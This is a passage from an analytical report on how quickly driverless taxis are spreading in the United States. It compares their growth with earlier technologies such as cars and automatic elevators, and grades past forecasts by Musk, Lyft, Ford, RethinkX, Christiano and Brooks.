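2. Vehicle supply is the best explanation for the slower national growth. The fleet's growth fell sharply just as the Jaguars ran out, though slower purchasing could also have been a response to weaker demand. New production lines should end this delay, unless trade rules stop the Ojai and Hyundai is late.
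3. California's slow approval definitely delayed San Diego and the other new areas. It probably cost far fewer rides than the freeway pause did, because new areas start small, and it ended in August.
4. Weak demand may have contributed, and it is the only one of these four that would suggest a low ceiling. The September recovery counts against it, while the slowdown before May counts somewhat in its favor.
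5. Operating costs, software recalls and the power cut have little evidence behind them as direct causes. States that have never allowed driverless service have none, although they could hold down the ceiling for years.

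## Is this slow compared with earlier technologies?

Robotaxis provide about 0.015% of Americans' trips, or one in 6,700. This estimate adds Waymo's roughly 640,000 rides a week to Tesla's 70,000–80,000, and assumes that 340 million people each make two trips a day. Cars and electric cars also started with tiny shares of their markets, so a small share alone doesn't show that robotaxis are spreading slowly. A fairer test is to compare them with earlier technologies at the same age.

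### How long earlier technologies took

Americans were using four motor vehicles in 1895. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) compares the number of cars from then on with the number of non-farm horses and mules. Cars passed 1% of the combined total shortly after 1900 and reached half in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and only 300,000 of these animals. The horse counts are rough, and some wagons needed more than one horse, but production records support the result, with cars making up half of new road vehicles by 1914.

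Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, first appeared on 1995 models. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), estimates that it was available on 7% of American vehicles in 2004 and 80% in 2023. Automotive Fleet reported an earlier HLDI estimate of 25% after 16 years, with 50% expected four years later. These shares include vehicles on which the feature was only an option, so they are somewhat higher than the share of vehicles that actually had it.

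The best long record for elevators is a count of their operators. The Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* shows about 13,000 elevator operators in 1900, 95,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The table below uses the share of the 1950 jobs that had disappeared. New elevators changed over sooner, from mostly needing an operator in 1950 to nearly all being automatic by 1959, according to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*, which gives no source.

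In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 56% in 2013. The share who had used a ride-hailing app rose from 15% in late 2015 to 36% in late 2018.

| Technology | What the share measures | Start | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | US cars and non-farm horses | 1895 | about 7 | about 15 | 22 |
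| Automatic elevators | US operator jobs lost since 1950 | 1950 | unknown | 5–6 | 17–18 |
| Stability control | US registered vehicles | 1995 | under 9 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Smartphones | US adults who own one | 1994 | under 17 | under 17 | about 19 |
| Ride-hailing apps | US adults who have ever used one | 2010 | under 6 | under 6 | over 8 |
| Battery-electric cars | All cars worldwide | 2010 | 10–11 | over 11 | over 11 |

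The electric car row starts with the Nissan Leaf and uses data from Jung and colleagues, which end at the start of 2022. The ride-hailing row overstates adoption of ride-hailing, since it counts someone who took one Uber in 2014 the same as someone who takes one every day.

A technology in this table can take a decade to reach 1% and still succeed, but it can also fall short of its manufacturers' expectations. In late 1900 Albert Pope, the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that cars would outnumber horses in the country's large cities within ten years (Flink, 2010, *Car Culture*). Ten years later, cars made up only about 12% of all cars and non-farm horses nationwide. The share was probably higher in the cities, but anyone who had planned around Pope's date would have had reason to call the car's adoption slow.

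### The starting-date problem

Four of the six technologies took about 20 years to reach half their market. This similarity depends partly on the choice of starting dates. The smartphone row starts with IBM's Simon, a touchscreen phone that went on sale in 1994. Starting with the iPhone in 2007 would cut the time to 50% from 19 years to six.

The start date is even less clear for elevators. The Health Care Blog, citing the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, dates elevator buttons to 1892 and the first operatorless elevator, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. Henn (2015) instead dates the automatic elevator to around 1900. Half of the operators' jobs had gone by about 1967, which is 17, 67 or 75 years after the start, depending on which date is used.

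Henn blames the long wait before 1950 on the public's unease, which elevator companies eased with a recorded voice and a big red stop button. But the earlier machines may also have been inadequate. Time's *Goods & Services* described a new Otis system as the first to make self-service elevators practical in busy office buildings, because an electronic controller could direct cars upward in the morning rush and downward at the end of the day. If earlier elevators couldn't handle crowds, building owners had good reason to keep their operators. In that case, counting from 1900 mostly measures how long engineers took to make a good enough product, while counting from 1950 measures how long owners took to buy it.

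Robotaxis could likewise be dated from Google's 2009 project, Waymo's 2020 public launch in Phoenix, or California's 2023 approval of paid driverless rides across San Francisco.

| Starting date | Age in December 2026 | Compared with cars and electric cars at that age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 project | almost 18 years | Far behind |
| 2020 public service | just over 6 years | Behind |
| 2023 San Francisco approval | just over 3 years | About level |

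Comparing robotaxis since 2009 with cars since 1895 makes robotaxis look very slow, but it counts robotaxis from the start of research and cars from their first recorded use on American roads. Almost 18 years after 1895, cars already made up more than a fifth of the combined number of cars and non-farm horses. But inventors had built cars with internal combustion engines in the 1880s, so cars also took 15 to 20 years to get from prototype to 1% of that total.

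Counting from 2020, robotaxis are behind by a smaller but still large margin. Cars had about 0.24% of their market after five years. Electric cars made up roughly 0.1% of the world's cars after six years, an estimate worked backward from the 2022 figure using their doubling time of about 15 months. Robotaxis have 0.015% of American trips. To reach 1% at the same age as electric cars did, their share would have to double about every nine months. Waymo's latest doubling time was 17 months or more.

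Measured from 2023, robotaxis' progress looks normal. Cars went from about 0.003% in 1897 to 0.24% in 1900, so they probably passed 0.015% about three years after their start. Electric cars were near 0.02% at that age. But counting from 2023 gives robotaxis a head start, because Waymo already had a working product and about 10,000 paid rides a week that year.

The best match for the first commercial sale of a car or phone is 2020, when the public could first order a ride with nobody at the wheel. Counting from then, robotaxis have spread slowly so far. The case for counting from 2023 instead is that the Phoenix service, like the early push-button elevator, may not have suited the market that mattered. Phoenix has wide, dry streets, and a company could not be sure that the same cars would work in San Francisco.

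The choice of market affects the comparison at least as much as the date. Waymo's share of ride-hailing in its San Francisco service area is about a thousand times the robotaxi share of American trips. Waymo took at most a year and a half to go from 1% to 10% of the city's ride-hailing spending. Cars took about eight years to go from 1% to 10% of all the road vehicles in a country, but that is a much harder market than ride-hailing in one city.

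The car's record also depends on what the total includes. Nakicenovic left out about 22 million horses and other draft animals that worked on farms. Including them lowers cars' 1910 share from 12% to about 2%. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of road transport, since most of them pulled plows. Leaving out private cars similarly makes sense for a study of taxis, but not for a claim that robotaxis will replace human drivers.

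### What makes adoption fast or slow

Price is the simplest factor. The new Otis elevators cost only 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators, and building owners no longer had to pay operators' wages. In New York, the number of operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. Norway exempted electric cars from its heavy taxes on new cars, and by the start of 2022, 25.3% of cars there were electric, compared with 0.9% in the United States. Ford's Model T became cheap enough for millions of Americans, but it cost 20–150% more abroad and spread much less there.

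Robotaxis do not yet have that kind of advantage. They compete with Uber and Lyft, but most trips in America are in the traveler's own car, where one more trip costs little beyond fuel and parking. Price will keep robotaxis mostly in the taxi market until rides are cheap enough to compete with that cost or to let a household give up a car.

How long a product lasts also limits how fast a new technology spreads. In 1923 just over 1% of new American cars had four-wheel brakes, and by 1927 they were standard on 90%. Stability control looks far slower, largely because the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) measures its share of all vehicles on the road, including old ones. Automotive Fleet reported that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles, but HLDI's 2024 forecast implies 39. One likely reason is that owners have been keeping their cars longer.

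This limit hardly affects robotaxis at their present scale, because passengers can use them without replacing their own cars. Long car lives will matter more if robotaxis have to replace cars that households already own, or if people want to buy driverless cars.

New infrastructure usually takes longer to spread than the vehicles that use it. Only 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, about half did in the 1940s, and 90% did in the 1980s. Cars finished replacing horses on the roads while most roads were still unsurfaced. Robotaxis depend even less on new infrastructure, because they can use existing streets. They need depots, chargers and maps, but a company can build those one city at a time.

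The need for permission is a bigger obstacle. Regulators sped up the adoption of stability control by requiring it on new light vehicles from September 2011. Antilock brakes were never required, but they were still on course to reach 95% of vehicles within 30 years of their introduction, according to *new safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012). Ride-hailing companies often opened in a city first and argued with officials later. A robotaxi company can't do that in California, where it needs approvals for each new area and regulators can halt its service immediately, as they did with Cruise.

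The speed of adoption also depends on whether many buyers or a few companies decide, but it can be slow even when one large company decides. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, moved from operators connecting calls by hand to automatic switches. An inventor had built the first automatic switch by 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and machines handled over half of the network by 1940, but the last local operators worked until 1978.

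AT&T had plenty of money and made its own equipment, so it had few of the usual reasons for delay. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, including billing, pricing and equipment design, so replacing the operators meant changing all of that too. Automatic switches were also worth much less in small towns than in large cities, where the number of possible connections made manual switching very complicated.

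Robotaxis resemble the telephone network in both respects. A company that removes the driver must find other ways to clean the car, close its doors, help passengers and deal with the police. The service also works best in dense cities, where the next passenger is close by. Automated taxis may remain unprofitable in rural Nebraska for decades after a company introduces them in San Francisco.

Robotaxis have two clear advantages over many slow technologies, since they need no new roads and passengers don't have to buy a car. Permission and price currently hold them back. Having few operators could either slow adoption or let it speed up abruptly, as it would if Waymo carried out its reported plan to quintuple its fleet.

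### Technologies that started small and stayed small

Every technology in the first table either became common or is still growing. The same is true of steam, electricity, the car, the internet and the smartphone, which an essay by Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, places on the same S-curve as robotaxis. The essay concludes that driving will remain an ordinary part of life for only another one or two decades.

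Such lists can't show how often slow starts lead to steep growth. Suppose 100 technologies each have a tiny share of their market after six years, and ten of them later take off. Someone who studies only those ten will see that all of them started slowly and may conclude that a slow start is a good sign, even though a slow starter had only a 10% chance of taking off.

Studies of S-curves can have this bias. Nakicenovic's work draws on a model by Fisher and Pry, which assumes that once a new technology has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will go on to take the rest. He reports that a broader version, which allows a technology to peak and decline, had succeeded in about 100 cases, but researchers generally choose cases in which they already know a substitution took place.

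Early electric cars are an exception to the few-percent rule. Around 1900, roughly a third of American cars were electric, but they had nearly disappeared by the 1930s, after gasoline cars became cheaper and easier to use. A forecaster in 1900 would have had much better evidence for electric cars than anyone has today for robotaxis, which have a far smaller share of a larger market. Electric cars succeeded about a century later, with different batteries.

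Ships with diesel or similar engines joined the American merchant fleet in the 1920s, but in the 1980s they still made up only a little over a tenth of its tonnage. Their share rose sharply during the Second World War, then fell back to its slow trend. Diesel engines took over most of the world's merchant shipping, though, so a technology can succeed globally while remaining a minor part of one country's fleet for 60 years.

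Even a useful product can remain uncommon. Curve-adaptive headlights turn with the steering wheel to light the road around a bend, and cars with them have fewer insurance claims. Yet IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* projected that they would gain only one percentage point a year and reach 10% of vehicles by 2023. HLDI later forecast that they would gain another seven percentage points by 2028, while most of the features it tracks would gain more than 15.

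HLDI's list is a somewhat fairer sample than a list of famous inventions, because it includes features that most cars still lack. Of the 11 features whose growth it forecasts to 2028, HLDI singles out only curve-adaptive headlights as lagging. Robotaxis may not do as well, because carmakers can add these features to cars that people are already buying, and none of them replaces the driver.

Complete replacement of human workers is much rarer. Of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had eliminated only elevator operator by the 2010s, according to research by the economist James Bessen described in the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). This is weak evidence of how many drivers robotaxis might replace, since an occupation can shrink by 90% and still be in the census, but it is a reason to doubt that robotaxis would reach 100%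 of trips, even after steep growth.

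## How have predictions of rapid replacement of human drivers fared?

In about 2012, company founders, carmakers and officials began predicting when driverless cars would be in general use. The table lists 13 of the best-known claims. None of those with a due date came true on time. Some were only a few years too early, while others were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
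| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, September 2013 | Software will handle 90% of miles driven | 2016 | Not met |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive by then |
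| Musk, May 2017 | A driver will be able to sleep at the wheel | About 2019 | Still not possible at the end of 2025 |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None in 2020, about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in two areas, with employees aboard |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
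| Lyft, about the same time | A billion driverless electric rides a year | 2025 | Waymo gave 15 million |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Private car ownership will "all but end" in major US cities | 2025 | Not met |
| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary, autumn 2016 | Families across the country will be able to call a driverless car | 2021 | Open to the public only around Phoenix |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume driverless car with no steering wheel, in a ride service | 2021 | Never launched |
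| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, with 30 cars |
| Waymo, May 2018 | Agreement to buy up to 62,000 minivans | None given | Waymo used hundreds and retired them in 2023 |

### What the forecasters said

Some of these people were more careful than their reputations suggest. At the signing of California's first driverless car law, Brin said "you can count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). But in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, Chea (2012) reported for the Associated Press that Brin predicted at the same event that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. The first prediction was about three years too early, while the second came true with two years to spare, if a taxi service in one metropolitan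 area counts.

Brin also said that Google's software still made the driver take over in construction zones. Fourteen years later, construction zones were a main reason for California's ban on driverless Waymos on freeways.

Foxx is remembered for the headline of BuzzFeed News' *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says*, but the article quotes him on a much smaller question, when people would be able to get into an autonomous car: "it could be five years, it could be less." Waymo met that prediction in four years. When a radio interviewer asked when self-driving vehicles would make up a quarter of the cars on the road, Foxx answered "I don't know about percentages," according to GBH (2016). He made his boldest claim in *The future of America is driverless*, an interview with Warren (2016) for The Verge, where he said that by 2021 autonomous vehicles would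 be operating across the country and that his daughter, who would turn 16 that year, would use a service instead of getting a driver's license.

In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer wrote that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" within five years. According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), he expected driverless cars to handle all of Lyft's rides within ten years, starting with cars on fixed routes in 2017 and low-speed cars on changeable routes from 2018. The figure of a billion rides a year comes from Lyft slides that also introduced Level 5, the company's self-driving unit. Lyft sold that unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, five months before the date by which Zimmer had expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides.

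In 2016, Ford made an unusually specific promise to have a Level 4 vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial operation in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints the press release. Ford put a billion dollars into Argo AI, a startup, to build the software, and closed the startup in October 2022.

General Motors' president, Dan Ammann, told investors that its self-driving technology would be ready for large-scale use in the most complex environments in 2019 "if we continue on the current rate of change." According to SupplyChainBrain, the company based its confidence on "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months. GM was extrapolating from the early part of a curve, but for the quality of the software rather than the number of users.

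Waymo's agreement was an option to buy, so treating it as a forecast is slightly unfair. Two months earlier, the company had also agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it said could provide about a million trips a day. That is 50 trips per car each day, about twice what a Waymo car makes now. Waymo got fewer than 4,000 Jaguars. Its reported plan for 2027 would bring its whole fleet to 20,000 cars, the number allowed under the 2018 Jaguar agreement alone.

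### Musk's moving date

Musk has made more forecasts than anyone else on the list, so his record shows how the predictions changed as the dates passed. In September 2013 he expected software to handle 90% of miles within three years. In December 2015 he said complete autonomy was about two years away, and in May 2017 he said people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted that Tesla would achieve full self-driving, or at least drive more safely than a human, by the end of that year. In July 2023 he conceded, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

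All of these dates were too early, whereas random errors would have made some too late. A listener could have learned to discount his predictions after the first few.

Musk's predictions were more accurate when the event was at most a year or so away and depended mainly on Tesla's own decisions. Tesla released its highway driver assistance in October 2015, roughly when he had said it would. It opened the Austin service on the day he named in June 2025, though with safety monitors in the cars, and that month a Tesla drove itself from the factory to a customer's home. No company could schedule complete autonomy the way Tesla scheduled these launches, because nobody knew how much work was left.

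He also predicted that by the end of 2026, millions of fully autonomous Teslas would be on the road and Tesla would offer driverless service in dozens of major cities. With less than four weeks left in the year, Tesla had driverless service in eight metropolitan areas.

### RethinkX's S-curve

The most explicit S-curve forecast came from the think tank RethinkX. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that driverless electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030. They called this outcome inevitable and criticized mainstream analysts for forecasting linear adoption instead of an S-curve.

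They argued that in 2021 regulators would approve the widespread use of cars that could drive anywhere without human help. From the first day, a ride in one would cost 16 cents a mile, compared with 65 cents for buying and running a new gasoline car and 34 cents for running a car already paid for. People would therefore give up their cars, first in dense cities. Once fleets carried 10–20% of passenger travel, growth would reinforce itself, because more robotaxis would shorten waits and the closure of gas stations and repair shops would make private cars less convenient. Most of the remaining 5% of miles would be rural.

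Everything in this chain depends on the 16-cent estimate. The largest part, 6 cents, was the cost of the car itself, which implies a car that costs about $30,000 and lasts 500,000 miles. Another 2.9 cents went on maintenance, 2.6 on the booking platform, 1.8 on electricity, 1.3 on finance, 0.9 on insurance and 0.3 on tax. Arbib and Seba also tested less favorable assumptions, but their worst case was still only 24.5 cents.

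That list has no separate item for remote assistance, depots or sending someone to close a door. Arbib and Seba also treated the cost per mile driven as the cost per mile with a passenger, which leaves out empty miles. If 48% of miles are empty, as in California last summer, 16 cents per mile driven becomes 31 cents per mile with a rider, which eliminates most of the cost advantage over a paid-off car.

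| Forecast in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread approval of cars that can drive anywhere, 2021 | Approval covers particular companies, vehicles and areas |
| A ride costs 16 cents a mile in 2021 and 10 cents in 2030 | Waymo charged about $5 a mile in San Francisco in early 2026 |
| Each car drives at least 100,000 miles a year | Waymo's cars averaged about 53,000 a year in spring 2026 |
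| At least 90% fewer crashes | Waymo calculates 82% fewer injury crashes |
| No shortage of cars, and 26 million robotaxis in 2030 | About 5,800 Waymo and Tesla robotaxis |
| No new gasoline cars sold after 2024 | Most new American cars still burn gasoline |
| 95% of passenger miles by 2030 | About 0.006% |

The last figure assumes that Waymo and Tesla together give about 715,000 rides a week, averaging 4.25 miles with 1.5 people aboard. That comes to about 240 million passenger miles a year, out of the 4 trillion that Arbib and Seba took as their starting point. Their predicted 95% share is not due for another four years, but the present share would have to rise about 16,000-fold to reach it.

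The safety assumption came closest, while price was the furthest off of the assumptions that drive the model, at roughly 30 times the forecast. Fares can differ from costs, but Arbib and Seba expected fierce competition to push fares down to cost. In California, only one company has been charging for driverless rides, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) warns of monopoly abuse if a single private company comes to dominate transportation. Costs may nevertheless be falling. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026) reports "tangible improvements" in what robotaxis earn relative to what they cost.

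The ten-year figure could still be defended, because the ten years were to be counted from widespread approval of cars that can drive anywhere, which hasn't happened. But this defense requires giving up the 2030 date.

San Francisco still offers a partial test. Arbib and Seba named it as one of the places where adoption would be fastest, and they expected robotaxis in the densest cities to overtake private cars in passenger miles within about three years of approval. More than three years after California approved paid driverless rides across the city, Waymo has at most about a quarter of ride-hailing even in the areas it has served longest, and ride-hailing is a small part of travel. Adoption has most likely fallen short because Waymo never offered the low fares that were supposed to make people sell their cars.

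RethinkX has since claimed success. In *From Prediction to Reality*, a look back after eight years, Libby points out that robotaxi services started in large cities and that their ridership was growing exponentially. Both are true, and the first was a real prediction, since no robotaxi service was operating in 2017. But Libby doesn't check the predictions of the 2021 trigger, the 16 cents or the end of gasoline car sales against what happened.

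The analysts whom Arbib and Seba criticized expected the change to take decades, with gasoline cars still on sale in the 2040s. So far, those analysts have been much closer on speed. They also expected people to own their self-driving cars, and RethinkX did better on that question.

### Why the forecasts failed

The 13 claims can be sorted by what stood in the way when each fell due. If no car could do what the forecaster described, the technology was not ready. If a car could do it but the law forbade it, legal permission came late. If a legal driverless service was running somewhere but was far too small to fulfill the prediction, the service had failed to scale.

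By this test, unready technology was the first obstacle for nine claims: Brin's, all five of Musk's, Zimmer's claim about Lyft rides, Ford's and General Motors'. The other four (Lyft's billion rides, the end of car ownership, Foxx's national service and Waymo's minivans) failed because a working service had not scaled. That slow scaling was partly due to unfinished technology too, because cars that worked in Phoenix in 2021 were not yet ready for every other city.

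Late permission was not the first obstacle in any of the 13 cases, although forecasters often named regulators as the main risk. Musk said in June 2016 that complete autonomy was less than two years away and that regulators would then need at least another year. In April 2020 he called regulatory approval "the big unknown" for that year's robotaxis. But Texas had legalized driverless cars in 2017. If Tesla had had a finished system, it could have carried passengers there without a monitor more than eight years before it began doing so in January 2026.

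The need for permission did cause delays once the cars worked. At the end of 2020, a year after General Motors' deadline, Cruise began testing cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. It then waited about a year and a half for permission to charge passengers.

Several forecasters were wrong about the product as well as the date. Musk's claims about sleeping at the wheel and crossing the country were about privately owned cars. In October 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, indicated that a self-driving car might be available to buy in about four years, according to Fortune (2015). Private cars are harder to automate because owners want them to work everywhere they go. A taxi company can start with much less capable software because it can choose which streets and weather to operate in, clean the sensors every night and keep staff on call to help.

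### Years late, or short by a factor of a hundred

Most predictions that a driverless service would exist by a given date were off by a few years. Brin's five-year prediction came true three years late. The national service Foxx predicted is five years late and still incomplete, though by 2026 families in more than a dozen metropolitan areas could call a driverless car. General Motors launched two and a half years late, with a far smaller service than it had described. Ford was the exception because it gave up on its planned service.

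Predictions about quantities were off by far more. Six years after Musk's deadline for a million robotaxis, Tesla had about 1,300. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, about 1.5% of the billion Lyft had predicted. Perhaps 1% of the 62,000 planned minivans materialized.

Waymo's rides doubled every five months from 2023 to early 2025. At that rate, if growth starts three years later than predicted, total rides on any given date will be about 150 times lower than predicted. Someone who predicts the number of rides can therefore seem much further off than someone who predicts a date, but is not necessarily a worse judge of the technology.

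However, the conversion depends on the growth rate, so a forecast that looked slightly early turns out to have been badly wrong when growth slows. Starting from the 2025 total, reaching a billion rides a year would take about two and a half years if rides doubled every five months, but more than eight years at the recent doubling time of 17 months.

### Were the optimists typical?

In October 2015, most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away, according to the same Fortune article that reported Urmson's four-year estimate. In February 2016, an NPR program on New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) played clips of people promising self-driving cars in "three to five years." By that August, Electrek described Ford's 2021 target as in line with most of the industry. In less than a year, the usual prediction had moved from the mid-2020s or later to about 2021.

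Predictions of near-total replacement remained unusual. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* described Zimmer's timeline as much more ambitious than that of carmakers, who expected that most consumers would only start buying autonomous vehicles by 2025. RethinkX also forecast a faster change than Moody's and IHS Automotive did, according to Business Fleet. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has reported that people in the field were sceptical, and Brooks published his own, more cautious dates in January 2018.

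The industry expected robotaxis to launch around 2021, but experts did not generally expect them to be everywhere by now. The people who did expect that were quoted more because their predictions were more striking.

The five optimists' predictions were also not fully independent, so their agreement in 2017 was weaker evidence than it appeared. Zimmer's essay cites Musk's view of how the change would happen. Arbib and Seba cite Musk's statement that all Teslas would be fully autonomous by the end of 2017, and they accept his claim that Tesla's driver assistance was already twice as safe as a human. Foxx had toured Silicon Valley companies, and he was quoting private-sector studies when he told NPR that the technology might cut road deaths by 80%.

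Nearly all of these forecasters stood to gain if people believed them. Musk was selling cars partly on the promise that software would later drive them. When Tesla investors sued over his timelines, a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery," or vague optimism. Zimmer ran Lyft, whose largest cost was drivers and which Fortune (2016) described as betting on self-driving cars. The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) reported that Ammann told a General Motors investor event that one robotaxi could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary car. Seba had a trademarked forecasting method and had written several books. Foxx had nothing to sell, though he was promoting a new federal policy on autonomous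 vehicles.

A financial interest in rapid replacement doesn't prove that forecasters were insincere, and the amount spent suggests many of them believed their predictions. Asplund's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts spending in the first wave, from 2015 to 2022, at more than $30 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, cited an estimate of more than $100 billion for Level 4 technology, according to Covering Companies (2022).

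Farley gave that number while explaining why Ford was closing Argo AI. "Profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off," he said in a statement (Fortune, 2022). He had an interest too, since he was defending Ford's decision.

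## Did sceptics and people who made dated bets forecast better?

In 2016, Ford and Lyft were promising driverless fleets by 2021. That year Paul Christiano made a more modest forecast, betting at even odds that self-driving ride-sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to thought even this was too optimistic, so he made about a dozen such bets. He lost them, because the first service that might have met his standard did not open until 2022, in Phoenix (Christiano 2023).

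### Christiano's ten cities

In April 2016, Christiano put the probability at 60%. At that probability, a bet at even odds has an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar staked. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. His dozen bets were all on nearly the same event, so they amount to a single wrong forecast.

In hindsight he thinks 30–40% would have been reasonable. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he now gives more weight to expert opinion, which can reflect obstacles that experts find hard to explain. He had asked three people who worked on self-driving cars, and they told him that 50% seemed crazy. The industry gave no hint of such doubts in its public promises at the time.

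Christiano also argues that 10% would have been "about as unreasonable a prediction as 60%," because the timing depended so much on chance, including the pandemic. One outcome can't show whether he's right. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For an event that didn't happen, 60% scores 0.36, 35% scores 0.12 and 10% scores 0.01, but 0% would have scored best, even though it would have been a reckless forecast. Still, one city out of ten wasn't close, and Christiano is probably too hard on the people who said 10%.

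A reader then asked him for a new forecast. His median was that a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in another 2.5 years, which meant late January 2026. At that point, Waymo was carrying the public in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It reached ten about a month after his date, when it launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February. All ten are among the 50 largest US metropolitan areas.

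The date can be later if cities are ranked by population within city limits. Orlando then falls outside the top 50, which leaves nine cities. Adding either San José, which Waymo reached in 2025 and which has more people than San Francisco, or Las Vegas, where Zoox was operating, makes ten. If only Waymo counts and the Bay Area is treated as one city, the total doesn't reach ten until 1 September, when San Diego and Denver opened.

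Whether a city counts may also depend on whether anyone can ride there. Christiano did not count San Francisco in July 2023, when the service there had a waiting list. Waymo has also opened newer cities gradually, and San Diego's service was not open to everyone until 14 October 2026. If a waiting list disqualifies a city, the tenth came later than February, by however long Waymo took to admit everyone in the cities it had just opened. In Austin and Atlanta, anyone can request a Waymo through Uber's app but may get a human driver instead.

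On most of these readings, Christiano's median was one to eight months early, which is very good for a 30-month forecast. He made it three months before Cruise, then operating in three cities, took its cars off the road. Luck probably helped, since he had changed the figure from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable his estimate was.

He was less confident about a stricter test, used in some of his original bets. It required a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, after allowing for days when bad weather stopped the cars. His median forecast for ten cities to meet this test was 3.5 years, or late January 2027. That now looks too early, because several of Waymo's newer cities had only a few dozen cars in September and its service doesn't cover all of any city.

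### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has publicly graded them every year since. Most of his dates mean "no earlier than." The table lists the predictions relevant to driverless taxis, with dates from the original post (Brooks, 2018).

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's own verdict | Position in December 2026 |
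| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "First driverless 'taxi' service in a major US city," with set stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Correct | Cruise began charging in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Such services over a wider area "in 10 major US cities," in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Had not happened by 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, without the dual use |
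| The same "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | 2028 | Correct, called early | Far short of 50 |
| A service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area" | 2032 | Looks as if it has happened, but humans help | Waymo in San Francisco since 2024 or earlier |
| Service on "all streets" in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open | Neither |
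| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizable area | 2027, and by 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" | None |

The first prediction was very accurate if the service had to be in the city itself. Cruise's June 2022 permit even had the limits on weather and hours that Brooks described. But if Waymo's 2020 launch around Phoenix counts, his date was more than a year too late. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks had already refused to count Waymo's earlier trial in the suburb of Chandler, the country's 84th-largest city, partly because the cars didn't run in the rain. His later scorecards give the date for this prediction as 2021 instead of 2022, although he says he has never changed the original text. This is probably a copying error, and it matters only if the Phoenix launch counts, in which case it reduces his error to less than three months.

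In July 2026 Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He reasoned in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that Waymo would double its cities to ten in 2026 and could not multiply them by five in 2027. Waymo had already reached ten in February, and it had 15 by October. To reach 50, it would have to slightly more than triple its cities in 2027, about what it managed in 2026. That would still be extraordinary because each new city needs cars and some need permits, so Brooks will almost certainly be right.

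A "no earlier than" date is a cautious forecast because it fails only if the event happens before that date. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would so far be wrong only about the things that have already happened. Christiano's medians could be wrong in either direction, so they are better evidence of how well he understood the pace of progress.

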